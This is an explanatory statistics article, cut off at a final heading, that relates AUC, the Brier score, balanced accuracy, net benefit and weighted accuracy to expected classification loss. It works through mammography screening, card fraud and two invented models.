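# What AUC, the Brier score and cost-weighted error say about expected loss when class ratios and error costs are unknown

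## The decision problem and the loss to be estimated

A binary classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into two classes, such as mammograms that show a cancer and those that don't, or fraudulent and legitimate card payments. Most such models output a number for each case, and the user picks a cutoff at or above which cases get further attention. Researchers who compare models usually report summary figures such as the error rate, the AUC (which measures how well a model ranks cases) or the Brier score (which measures how accurate its probabilities are). Someone choosing a model to use mostly wants to know how much loss its mistakes will cause. Statisticians have worked out exact relations between the summary figures and this loss, but these depend on facts that are often missing when models are compared, chiefly how common each class will be and how bad each kind of mistake is.

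### Two kinds of error

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, and the programme recalls her for more tests if a consensus conference still considers a finding suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where the radiologists could choose to read with AI support. The programme recalled about 42 women in every 1,000. About 6 of the 42 had cancer, and the other 36 had the extra tests without having the disease.

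A positive is a case that the model or the reader should flag, here a woman with cancer. Everyone else is a negative. Flagging a negative is a false positive, and failing to flag a positive is a false negative, or miss. A programme can count its false positives within weeks, but counting misses takes years of follow-up because they are discovered only when a cancer is found between screening rounds.

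The Swedish MASAI trial had that follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading in this randomised trial of about 106,000 women. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 cancers found between screening rounds per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. For cancers found at screening, the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. The totals are about 8 and 7 cancers per 1,000 women, so the prevalence π, the share of cases that are positive, was roughly 0.0075.

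The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives flagged, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of positives missed. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade magazine, reports that the readers caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both arms. FNR was therefore 0.195 with AI support and 0.262 without, and FPR was 0.015 in both arms. If π is 0.0075, that means about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women in each arm, and about 1.5 misses with AI support and 2.0 without.

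A useful measure of loss has to include how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. The error rate counts them equally. It is 1.6% with AI support and 1.7% without, but it would be 0.75% for a programme that recalled nobody, which would be wrong only about the women with cancer. Few people would end screening for that reason, because they think a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall.

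### Putting costs on the errors

Let C_FP be the cost of one false positive and C_FN the cost of one miss. The cost proportion is

c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN),

a number between 0 and 1. A small c means that misses are the expensive error, c = 1/2 means that the two errors cost the same, and a c near 1 means that false alarms are the thing to avoid. If t is the threshold, and a case gets flagged when its score s is at least t, then the loss per case is

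Q(t; c) = 2 [ c(1−π) FPR(t) + (1−c) π FNR(t) ].

Here (1−π) FPR(t) is the share of all cases that are false positives, and π FNR(t) is the share that are misses. The factor of 2 makes the two error costs sum to 2, so when c = 1/2 each error costs 1 and Q is the ordinary error rate.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, use this loss to connect the common metrics. They call the low-scoring class positive, so their c is the weight on misses, and swapping the class labels turns their formula into the one above. The scaling also varies from paper to paper. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, let the costs sum to 1 and put the 2 into the weights they use to average over costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*,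 also let the costs sum to 1, but their theorem on the Brier score leaves the 2 out, so a numerical check will be off by a factor of two.

The formula has no terms for correct decisions, though these can have costs too, such as the surgery that follows a true positive in screening. Leaving them out does not affect comparisons between models on the same population. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) contains the algebra. When all four costs are weighted by how often their outcomes occur, the expected cost is a baseline, πC_TP + (1−π)C_TN, which is the same for every model, plus the two error terms with net costs C_FP − C_TN and C_FN − C_TP. C_FP and C_FN above are therefore best read as the extra cost of getting a case wrong instead of right.

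However, the baseline does depend on π. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticised the cost table supplied with a dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. Suppose a bank sees two applicants who would repay and two who would default, and lends to one of each. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends up 4 down. If all four applicants would repay and the bank lent to all of them, it would end up 4 up. The difference is 8, but the table gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The missing 2 is the profit available from the two extra applicants in the second group who would repay. The table's net costs are still right, and so are the lending decisions that follow from them. Q has the same limitation: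 it ranks models correctly on one population, but a difference in Q between two populations is not the whole difference in money.

### Where the threshold should go

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Flagging it has an expected cost proportional to (1−p)c, since the flag is a mistake only if the case is negative. Not flagging it has an expected cost proportional to p(1−c). Flagging has the lower or equal expected cost when (1−p)c ≤ p(1−c), which simplifies to p ≥ c. Prevalence does not appear in this condition because p already accounts for it.

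A user sees the score s and not p. The rule "flag when s ≥ c" is therefore the right one if scores can stand in for probabilities, and the condition for that is calibration: among cases given score s, a share s are positive. The same answer comes out of the loss formula. Let f₁ and f₀ be the densities of the scores of positives and negatives. Setting the derivative of Q with respect to t to zero gives

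c = π f₁(t) / [ π f₁(t) + (1−π) f₀(t) ].

The right-hand side is the share of positives among cases with score t. In a calibrated model, that share equals t, so t = c.

A decision at a single known c doesn't require full calibration. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that each case's score only has to lie on the same side of c as its true frequency. The scores can otherwise be badly miscalibrated without increasing the user's loss. Calibration also isn't enough to make a model good. A forecaster who gives every case the score π is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish one case from another.

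The rule also lets us infer a cost proportion from a chosen threshold. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, recommends urgent referral for suspected cancer when a patient's symptoms carry a risk of at least about 3%. Its guideline group chose that figure after weighing the benefit of earlier diagnosis against the clinical and financial costs of referring more people. Acting at 3% makes sense if c is about 0.03, which means a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral. Few recommendations in the earlier guideline used a threshold below 5%, which corresponds to a ratio of 19.

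Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) note in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* that the 3% threshold refers to the average risk of everyone with a given symptom. Some of those people are at far lower or higher risk, so applying it differs from referring each person whose own risk is 3%. They also argue that cheap and harmless tests could justify a lower threshold than endoscopy does. So there may be no single c even for cancer referrals within one country.

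Still, 0.03 is adequate for recalculating the MASAI results. With c = 0.03 and π = 0.0075, Q is 0.0037 with AI support, 0.0047 without it, and 0.0146 for a programme that recalls nobody. Recalling nobody now has the highest Q, although it had the fewest errors in the plain count. It has a lower Q than the AI-supported arm only if c is above about 0.29, which means treating a missed cancer as less than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

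In some applications c changes from one case to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank can refuse or approve a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. The net cost of a false positive is therefore 20 + 0.02x and that of a miss is 20 + x, so c is about 0.40 for a $10 payment and 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. If both payments are 95% likely to be legitimate, the bank should refuse the $1,000 payment and approve the $10 one.

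### Skew

Prevalence and costs enter the loss only as products, c(1−π) and (1−c)π. One can fold them into a single number, the skew:

z = c(1−π) / [ c(1−π) + (1−c)π ].

Here z is the share of the loss weight that falls on false positives. Dividing Q by the total weight 2[c(1−π) + (1−c)π] gives z FPR(t) + (1−z) FNR(t), where π and c appear only through z. When the classes are equally common, z = c.

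In the screening example z is about 0.80, so four fifths of the weight falls on false alarms. A missed cancer costs 32 times as much as a false alarm, but there are about 132 healthy women for every woman with cancer. This is why screening programmes put so much effort into keeping recall rates low. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), which treats cutoffs for blood tests, notes that prevalence can be folded into the costs in this way but keeps the two separate because the result is easier to interpret. Separating them seems sensible when one is much better known than the other. Prevalence can often be estimated from records, whereas the cost of an error is partly a value judgement.

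### What people know when they compare models, and what they know later

Prevalence and costs together make up the operating condition. If the people comparing models know it, they have little need for a summary metric. They can put π and c into Q, find each model's best threshold on validation data, and choose the model with the lowest loss.

People comparing models usually don't know the operating condition, meaning the class ratio and the error costs. A hospital may buy a model that its developers tested on patients from elsewhere. According to Flores, Smith and colleagues, developers of medical scores also often deliberately train them on more balanced classes than doctors will meet in practice. The costs may depend on the patient, or on how many beds are free. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore distinguish evaluation time, when someone compares models, from deployment time, when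 someone uses one. In their view, the operating condition is commonly unknown at evaluation time and known at deployment time.

*Partial VOROS* (2025) follows this division in its experiments on intensive care records. It first selects one model using its ROC curve on validation data and a uniform spread of cost ratios between a minimum and a maximum. It then sets a threshold for each cost ratio and applies those thresholds unchanged to the test data. Because the model is selected before the cost ratio is known, the selection has to rest on an average over the possible ratios.

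To take that average one needs two further ingredients. The first is a threshold rule, T, a procedure that turns an operating condition into a threshold. "Always use 0.5" is one such rule and "use c" is another. The second is a cost distribution, w(c), which gives a weight to each possible cost proportion. Expected loss is then

L = ∫₀¹ Q(T(c); c) w(c) dc.

A model's expected loss is defined only once T and w are fixed, and changing either can reverse which of two models has the lower loss.

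Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two models for the same data, a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model that tends to give overconfident scores) and a decision tree. The AUC was 0.791 for naive Bayes and 0.671 for the tree, which favours naive Bayes. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.328 against 0.231, which favours the tree. They then computed the expected loss of both under three threshold rules, with all cost proportions weighted equally:

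| Threshold rule | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Set so that a share c of cases falls below it | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The tree is better under the first two rules. The lowest figure in the table belongs to naive Bayes, for a user who ignores the size of its scores and goes by their order. (The second row repeats the Brier scores, for a reason that takes a short proof.)

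The bank's $1,000 payment has a small c and its $10 payment a large one, but the two errors on the $1,000 payment together cost about 21 times as much as those on the $10 payment. An average over c alone would treat the payments as equally important. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore define w(c) as the frequency of each c multiplied by the average total cost at that c, rescaled to integrate to 1. Someone who adopts a uniform w is assuming that frequency times average total cost is the same at every c. This is different from assuming that all values of c are equally frequent, and arguably harder to check.

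### The metrics

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate, 1 − FNR(t), against FPR(t) as the threshold t runs over all values. It runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nothing is flagged, to (1, 1), where it is so low that everything is flagged. The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting one half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for scores that carry no information. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring every score between 0 and 1 miscalibrates a calibrated model but leaves its AUC unchanged.

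The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)², where s is the model's score for a case and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better. Unlike the AUC, it depends on the actual values of the scores, and a model can do badly on it because its scores are poorly calibrated or because they separate the classes poorly. A model that gives every case the score π, the proportion of positives, has a Brier score of π(1−π), which is 0.25 when the classes are balanced.

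### Two models to compare

For simplicity, the later calculations use two invented models and assume that positives and negatives are equally common (π = 1/2). Skew and cost proportion are then equal, and the loss is c FPR(t) + (1−c) FNR(t).

Model A gives graded scores between 0 and 1. The scores of positives have density 2s and those of negatives 2(1−s), so positives are concentrated near 1 and negatives near 0, with considerable overlap. At score s the share of positives is 2s / [2s + 2(1−s)] = s, so A is calibrated. Integrating the densities gives FPR(t) = (1−t)² and FNR(t) = t².

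Model B is a yes/no test that catches 60% of positives and never flags a negative. A "yes" is always right, so its score is 1. The "no" results contain 40% of the positives and all of the negatives, so the share of positives among them is 0.4/1.4 = 2/7. With scores of 1 and 2/7, B is calibrated as well.

A has the higher AUC, at 0.833. B's is 0.80, because a positive has a 60% chance of scoring 1, above every negative, and otherwise ties with them. B has the better (lower) Brier score, 1/7 (0.143) against 1/6 (0.167) for A.

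Both models are calibrated, so a user who knows the cost proportion c does best to set the threshold at c. The loss for A is then c(1−c)² + (1−c)c² = c(1−c). For B, when c is at most 2/7, even a "no" case is risky enough to flag, so the user flags everybody and the loss is c. When c is above 2/7, the user flags only the "yes" cases and misses 40% of positives, so the loss is 0.4(1−c).

A plot of these losses against c is the model's loss curve. Some points on the two curves:

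| c | A miss costs, relative to a false positive | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 times | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 times | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 times | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | the same | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | a quarter | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The curves cross at c = 0.4. If a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false positive, A is the better model, and otherwise B is. A doctor screening for a dangerous disease would want A, while someone who should act only on near-certain cases, say because each flag leads to an arrest, would want B. A's expected loss is 0.087 if c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2, and 0.167 if c is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1. B's is 0.100 in both cases.

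## Error rate and cost-weighted error at a fixed threshold

The last table gives the losses of A and B when the user knows c and sets the threshold to match it. But the threshold often stays fixed. Some tests give only a yes-or-no result, and a lot of software uses a threshold of 0.5 unless someone changes the setting. FPR and FNR are then fixed, and only c varies from one use to the next.

### Only the mean cost matters

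For a fixed threshold t, Q(t; c) is a straight line in c. The average of a straight line over any distribution is its height at the mean, so if m is the mean of c under the cost distribution w,

L = 2 [ m(1−π) FPR(t) + (1−m) π FNR(t) ] = Q(t; m).

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this, with the corollary that the expected loss is the ordinary error rate if m = 1/2, just as Q is at c = 1/2. In the first row of their table, 0.510 for naive Bayes and 0.375 for the decision tree are the models' error rates at a threshold of 0.5.

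At a fixed threshold, the cost distribution affects expected loss only through its mean. Costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 therefore give the same expected loss as costs that are 0.01 half the time and 0.99 the other half. Critics of the error rate usually object that it treats the two errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues, in their critique of classification metrics, point out that in criminal sentencing this makes wrongful imprisonment no worse than wrongful release. With a fixed threshold the assumption is a bit weaker, since the two costs only have to be equal on average.

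Because w gives more weight to cases with more at stake, m is the average cost of a false positive divided by the average total cost of the two errors. If the bank's $10 and $1,000 payments are equally common, the plain average of their two cost proportions is 0.22, but the correct value of m is about 0.05, because nearly all the money is in the large payments. A user who can't describe the whole distribution may still be able to estimate the two average costs, which is enough when the threshold is fixed.

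At a threshold of 1/2, model A's FPR and FNR are both 0.25, so its loss is 0.25 whatever c is. Model B flags only its "yes" cases, so its loss is 0.4(1−c).

| Threshold | Cost proportion | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | mean of 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

When c = 0.2, flagging everyone gives a cost-weighted error of only 0.20, so a user who leaves the threshold at 1/2 would do better to ignore both models and flag everyone. Moving the threshold to 0.2 makes A useful again, but it makes B flag everyone.

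A well-chosen fixed threshold doesn't necessarily add much loss. For a calibrated model the best fixed threshold is m, the mean of c, because the expected loss equals the loss at a known cost of m. If c is uniform between 0 and 0.2, A's expected loss is 0.090 with the threshold fixed at 0.1 and 0.087 if the user adjusts it for each c. If c is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected loss is 0.25 with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and 0.167 with adjustment, so adjusting reduces the loss much more.

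### Balanced accuracy and Youden's index

The same argument applies to skew, where the loss z FPR(t) + (1−z) FNR(t) is linear in z. If the mean of z is 1/2, the expected loss is (FPR + FNR)/2, which is the balanced error rate, or one minus the balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is therefore the fixed-threshold metric for someone who expects both prevalence and costs to vary, with neither class weighted more heavily on average.

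If prevalence is known, a skew of 1/2 determines the cost proportion, because z = 1/2 exactly when c = π. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, likewise shows that the balanced error rate is an expected cost in which each error costs the inverse of its class's frequency. A miss is then (1−π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is 132 for the MASAI women, while NICE's referral threshold implies a ratio of 32.

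An imaginary test that catches 90% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, slightly above the 0.895 of AI-supported reading in MASAI. But it would recall about 99 healthy women per 1,000 instead of 15, and at c = 0.03 its loss is 0.0074, twice that of AI-supported reading. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, also warns that balanced accuracy can make a system look more useful than it is, because a low false positive rate still produces a prohibitive number of false alarms when disease is rare.

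Two older statistics are balanced accuracy in other units. Youden's index is J = TPR − FPR, where TPR = 1 − FNR, so the balanced error rate is (1−J)/2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of the two classes, which is the largest J that any threshold achieves. With costs inversely proportional to class size, the loss at the best threshold is therefore

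Q = 2π(1−π)(1 − KS).

KS is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) describe the KS costs as those that make the total cost of misclassifying every positive equal to that of misclassifying every negative. If there are 1,000 legitimate card payments for each fraud, a missed fraud then counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio may be roughly right, since a false alarm can cost little more than a phone call and a fraud can cost thousands of dollars, but the cost ratio need not match the class ratio.

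Youden wrote in 1950 that his index, J, treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that this holds only when half the population has the disease, and that otherwise the relative costs J implies change with prevalence. An oncologist who uses J to set cutoffs for a lung cancer test implicitly treats a missed cancer as less serious in men than in women, because more men have the disease. Smits accepts that J can suit a health system that wants sensitive tests for rare conditions and specific ones for common conditions, but objects to using it by default.

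J also has a use unrelated to the cost of individual errors. Developers now often have one language model, a "judge", grade the outputs of others to compare how often each produces, say, a harmful answer. If the true rate is p, the measured rate averages FPR + J·p. The expected measured difference between two models is therefore J times the true difference, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by J or balanced accuracy for this reason.

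### When the costs are known

If c and π are known, Q(t; c) is the metric, and no averaging is needed. The trouble is that a value like 0.0037 is hard to read. Ferrer's solution is to divide by the loss of the better of the two policies that ignore the model. Always flagging loses 2c(1−π) and never flagging loses 2(1−c)π, so the normalised loss is

Q(t; c) / ( 2 min[ c(1−π), (1−c)π ] ).

A classifier that scores above 1 does worse than the best rule that treats every case the same. Researchers in speaker recognition have long used this kind of expected cost, including in the evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. For MASAI at c = 0.03, the score is 0.26 with AI support and 0.32 without. With equal costs, the score with AI support would be about 2.2, because recalling nobody makes fewer errors. In the worked example at c = 0.2, A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.6 with the threshold left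 at 1/2. Moving the threshold to 0.2 lowers these scores to 0.8 and 1.

An easy mistake is to set the threshold from the costs and then report plain accuracy. At a threshold of 0.2, A is right 66% of the time. Its developer could increase that to 75% by raising every score to the power 2.32, which turns 0.5 into 0.2. A user with c = 0.2 would then lose 0.25 instead of 0.16. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure improper if wrong probabilities can score better than the correct ones on average. It finds that all the classification measures it reviewed are improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 0.5 or the prevalence.

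The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and TPR, is not an expected cost. Ferrer shows that 1 − F1 is the error rate divided by the sum of π and the share of cases flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive. One system misses 40 of them and raises no false alarms. Another misses none and raises 40 false alarms. Both make 40 errors, but F1 is 0.75 for the first and 0.83 for the second. Preferring the second may be sensible if misses are worse than false alarms, but then it would be better to state how much worse and use Q.

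### Net benefit and the decision curve

Medical researchers usually express the known-cost loss in a different way. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin start from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment, and read the patient's cost ratio off it, as one can with NICE's 3%. For a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer or more, c is 0.2 and a missed cancer counts as much as four unnecessary biopsies. Net benefit counts true positives per case and subtracts false positives at that exchange rate:

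NB(t) = π TPR(t) − (1−π) FPR(t) · t/(1−t).

To connect it with Q, set t = c and replace TPR by 1 − FNR:

NB(c) = π − [ (1−c) π FNR(c) + c(1−π) FPR(c) ] / (1−c) = π − Q(c; c) / (2(1−c)).

Net benefit and Q therefore rank models identically at any single c. The relation doesn't require calibration, because the error rates are the ones the threshold actually produces.

At c = 0.2, NB is 0.5 − 0.16/1.6 = 0.40 for A and 0.375 for both B and flagging everyone. Per 1,000 cases, A finds 480 of the 500 positives and raises 320 false alarms, whereas flagging everyone finds all 500 and raises 500 false alarms. A therefore finds 20 fewer positives but raises 180 fewer false alarms. Four false alarms count as much as one true positive, so avoiding 180 is worth 45 true positives. The net gain is 25 true positives per 1,000 cases, or 0.025 per case.

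A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, together with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The strategy with the highest line at a patient's threshold is best for that patient. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), Vickers, Cronin and colleagues drew one for 740 men whose blood tests had led to biopsies, about a quarter of whom had cancer. Their model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man at thresholds above about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying none at thresholds up to about 90%. They guessed that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model looked useful for nearly all of them, and no one had to agree on a single value of c. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5%, which accepts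 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which accepts 1.5.

The curves can overstate a model's net benefit when researchers build and test it on the same patients. When Vickers and colleagues refitted their model on samples with only 20 cancers, the apparent net benefit at a 25% threshold averaged 0.130, compared with 0.117 for the full dataset. Repeated cross-validation, which predicts each patient's outcome using a model fitted without that patient, lowered the average to 0.110.

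Ferrer prefers the normalised loss because a net benefit alone doesn't show whether a model beats the trivial policies. The two reference lines on a decision curve provide that comparison, but a single net benefit in a table needs the treat-all figure next to it. The factor 1/(1−c) also changes along the curve, so averaging net benefit over thresholds weights the costs differently from averaging Q. This difference is part of the background to a dispute between medical statisticians and defenders of the Brier score.

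### Weighted accuracy

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a version of accuracy that counts each positive with weight 1−c and each negative with weight c:

WA = [ (1−c) TP + c TN ] / [ (1−c) P + c N ],

where TP and TN are the numbers of positives and negatives that the model gets right, and P and N the totals in each class. Dividing top and bottom by the number of cases gives WA = 1 − [ z FPR + (1−z) FNR ]. It is one minus the skew-scaled loss. At a given prevalence it falls in a straight line as total cost rises, so it ranks models correctly, and it equals accuracy at c = 1/2 and balanced accuracy at c = π.

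Weighted accuracy (WA) runs from 0, when every case is wrong, to 1. In MASAI at c = 0.03, WA is 0.95 with AI support and 0.94 without, while recalling nobody scores 0.80. Ferrer's normalisation shows the difference between the arms more clearly.

Lombardo and colleagues find the same linear relation to total cost in three older metrics. The C-score divides total cost by the number of positives times the cost of a false positive. Mean subjective utility is a rescaled total cost, and Hand's H-measure averages cost over a distribution of c. They also tested metrics on simulated choices between classifiers, using customer-specific costs from a telecoms dataset. With 20% positives and misses 99 times as costly as false positives, choosing by accuracy or Youden's index cost 591 units more than the best available choice, and choosing by WA cost 1 unit more. With 1% positives and false positives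 nine times as costly as misses, choosing by Youden's index or F1 cost 3,155 units more, while choosing by accuracy or WA gave the best choice.

The H-measure with its default distribution had exactly the same excess cost as accuracy in all four scenarios. The fixed-threshold result explains this. Each candidate was a single yes/no rule and the default distribution has a mean of 1/2, so H ranked the candidates by error rate. With the distribution fitted to the actual costs, H did as well as WA.

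These tests somewhat favored WA because it used the true average costs. The simulated classifiers also picked customers at random within each class, so none was especially good or bad at spotting the expensive ones. Even so, WA tracked total cost much less closely when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than 60% of the revenue.

Lombardo and colleagues suggest asking users who can't name a cost ratio to rank a few deliberately bad models. Suppose 5% of cases are positive, and a user prefers a model that finds every positive but flags 60% of negatives to one that flags nobody. The user also prefers a model that gets 60% of each class wrong to one that flags everybody. Together, these answers imply that a miss is between 11.4 and 12.7 times as bad as a false positive. That range is surprisingly narrow, and I doubt many people would give both answers if they saw what followed from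 them.

WA depends on the class ratio of the test data, so values from two datasets are comparable only if both have the same share of positives. To predict the cost of using a model elsewhere, a user has to estimate the prevalence there and reweight each class by the ratio of its future share to its share in the test data. This assumes that FPR and FNR stay the same in the new population. Lombardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the common practice of rebalancing a dataset until the classes are equal in size and then maximising accuracy. When the test data have the same prevalence as the population where the model will be used, this practice minimises total cost only if c is close to π.

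## Setting the threshold equal to the cost proportion: the Brier score and its relatives

A user who keeps the threshold fixed makes the same decisions whether a miss is twice or fifty times as bad as a false alarm. A user who learns the cost proportion c before acting, and who reads the scores as probabilities, can set t = c instead. The second row of the table for naive Bayes and the decision tree used this rule, and the expected losses there, 0.328 and 0.231, equal the two models' Brier scores. This equality holds for every model and dataset, as long as w gives all cost proportions equal weight.

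### A squared difference for every case

Under the scaling in Q, one false positive costs 2c and one miss costs 2(1−c). Take a negative with score s. A user whose c is at most s flags it and pays 2c. A user with a larger c leaves it alone and pays nothing. Averaged over all c from 0 to 1, the case costs

∫₀ˢ 2c dc = s².

For a positive with score s, the users who go wrong are those with c above s. They miss it and pay 2(1−c), which averages to

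∫ₛ¹ 2(1−c) dc = (1−s)².

Each result is the squared difference between the score and the outcome. Taking the mean over all cases gives

∫₀¹ Q(c; c) dc = Brier score.

A legitimate card payment with a fraud score of 0.3 therefore adds 0.09 to the total, because only users with c up to 0.3 block it. A fraudulent payment with the same score adds 0.49, because all users with c above 0.3 let it through.

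Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove the result by integrating over the score densities, without assuming calibration. They point out that it holds however poor the probabilities are. If the probabilities are poor, a user who sets t = c makes bad decisions, and the Brier score is the average loss from those decisions.

For models A and B, integrating the loss over c gives the Brier scores from the worked example. The loss of A is c(1−c), which integrates to 1/6. The loss of B is c up to c = 2/7 and 0.4(1−c) after that. The areas under these two pieces are 2/49 and 5/49, which add up to 1/7.

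At a fixed threshold only the mean of c mattered, but when t = c the whole distribution matters. Suppose c is 0.01 half the time and 0.99 the other half. With t = 1/2, A's expected loss is 0.25, the same as for a uniform c. With t = c, it is about 0.01, compared with 0.167 for a uniform c. Most decisions are easy for users with extreme costs, because few cases score below 0.01 or above 0.99.

The identity depends on the scale of the costs. If the two costs sum to 1 instead of 2, the average loss is half the Brier score, so A's average loss would be 1/12. The Brier score theorem of Flores and colleagues omits this factor of 1/2. Their theorem for log loss, another common score for probabilities, is correct, so only the Brier score theorem needs correcting before the two are compared.

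### Brier curves and the cost of miscalibration

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the plot of Q(c; c) against c the Brier curve, since the area under it is the Brier score. On a finite test set, the curve is a straight line between neighbouring scores, because moving c there doesn't change any decision. When c passes the score of a negative, the user stops flagging that case and the loss drops by 2c/n, where n is the number of cases. When c passes the score of a positive, the loss rises by 2(1−c)/n.

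The curve shows at which cost proportions a model incurs most of its loss. Suppose the developer of model A reports s² instead of s. The order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUC of 0.833, but the new scores understate the risk. A case with a 50% chance of being positive now gets a score of 0.25. Setting the threshold at c is now equivalent to setting it at √c on the old scale, so FPR is (1−√c)², FNR is c, and the loss is 2c(1−√c).

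| c | Loss with A's own scores | Loss with squared scores | Loss from flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.169 | 0.800 |

The Brier score, which is the area under the curve, rises from 1/6 to 1/5. The change makes little difference to users who mainly want to avoid false alarms. But those who think a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm (c below 0.25) would now do better to ignore the model and flag everyone, even though it ranks cases as well as before.

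The increase of 1/30 is all calibration loss. To see why, take the cases with score s and let p be the share of them that are positive. Their mean squared error is p(1−s)² + (1−p)s², which rearranges to

(s − p)² + p(1−p).

Averaged over all cases, the first term is the calibration loss and the second is the refinement loss. When A's scores are squared, a case that scored s has p = s and a new score of s². The old scores are uniformly distributed overall, so the calibration loss is the average of (s² − s)², or 1/5 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/30. The refinement loss is the average of s(1−s), which is still 1/6.

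Calibration loss also has a meaning in terms of decisions. If a case has a true probability p and the model gives it a score s above p, users with c between p and s flag it when they shouldn't. Each of them loses 2(c − p) by doing so, and users with any other c lose nothing. Averaged over all c from 0 to 1, the loss is exactly (s − p)². If s is below p, the users in between fail to flag a case that they should have flagged, and the sum comes out the same. So the calibration loss is what users lose by believing the scores, and the refinement loss is what they would lose anyway if they knew the true p for each score. (The refinement loss also turns out to be an area under a cost curve.)

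Naive Bayes and the decision tree differ mostly in how much of their loss recalibration can remove. Giving every case a score of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, so naive Bayes, at 0.328, does worse than that when its scores are taken literally. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, a preprint of the same work, calculate the loss that remains after the best recalibration that keeps cases in the same order but may merge neighbouring scores. The remaining loss is 0.095 for naive Bayes and 0.209 for the tree. Recalibration would therefore remove about 70% of the loss of naive Bayes and only about 10% of the tree's, leaving naive Bayes far ahead. These figures are an optimistic limit because the recalibration is fitted to the test labels. Fitting it on other data would remove less of the loss.

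Recalibration of this kind doesn't require choosing a cost distribution. The standard method, isotonic regression, finds the increasing function of the scores that minimises the Brier score, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the same function minimises log loss and any other proper scoring rule.

Calibration loss and refinement loss are hard to measure on a finite test set, because p is then a frequency, and estimating it takes several cases with the same score. If every case has its own score, each p is 0 or 1, the refinement loss is zero, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration loss. Researchers therefore usually group cases with similar scores into bins, but then the two parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Wider bins also hide miscalibration inside each bin. The Brier score is more reliable than either part, and a small difference in calibration loss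 between two models may come from the binning.

### What it is worth to know the cost

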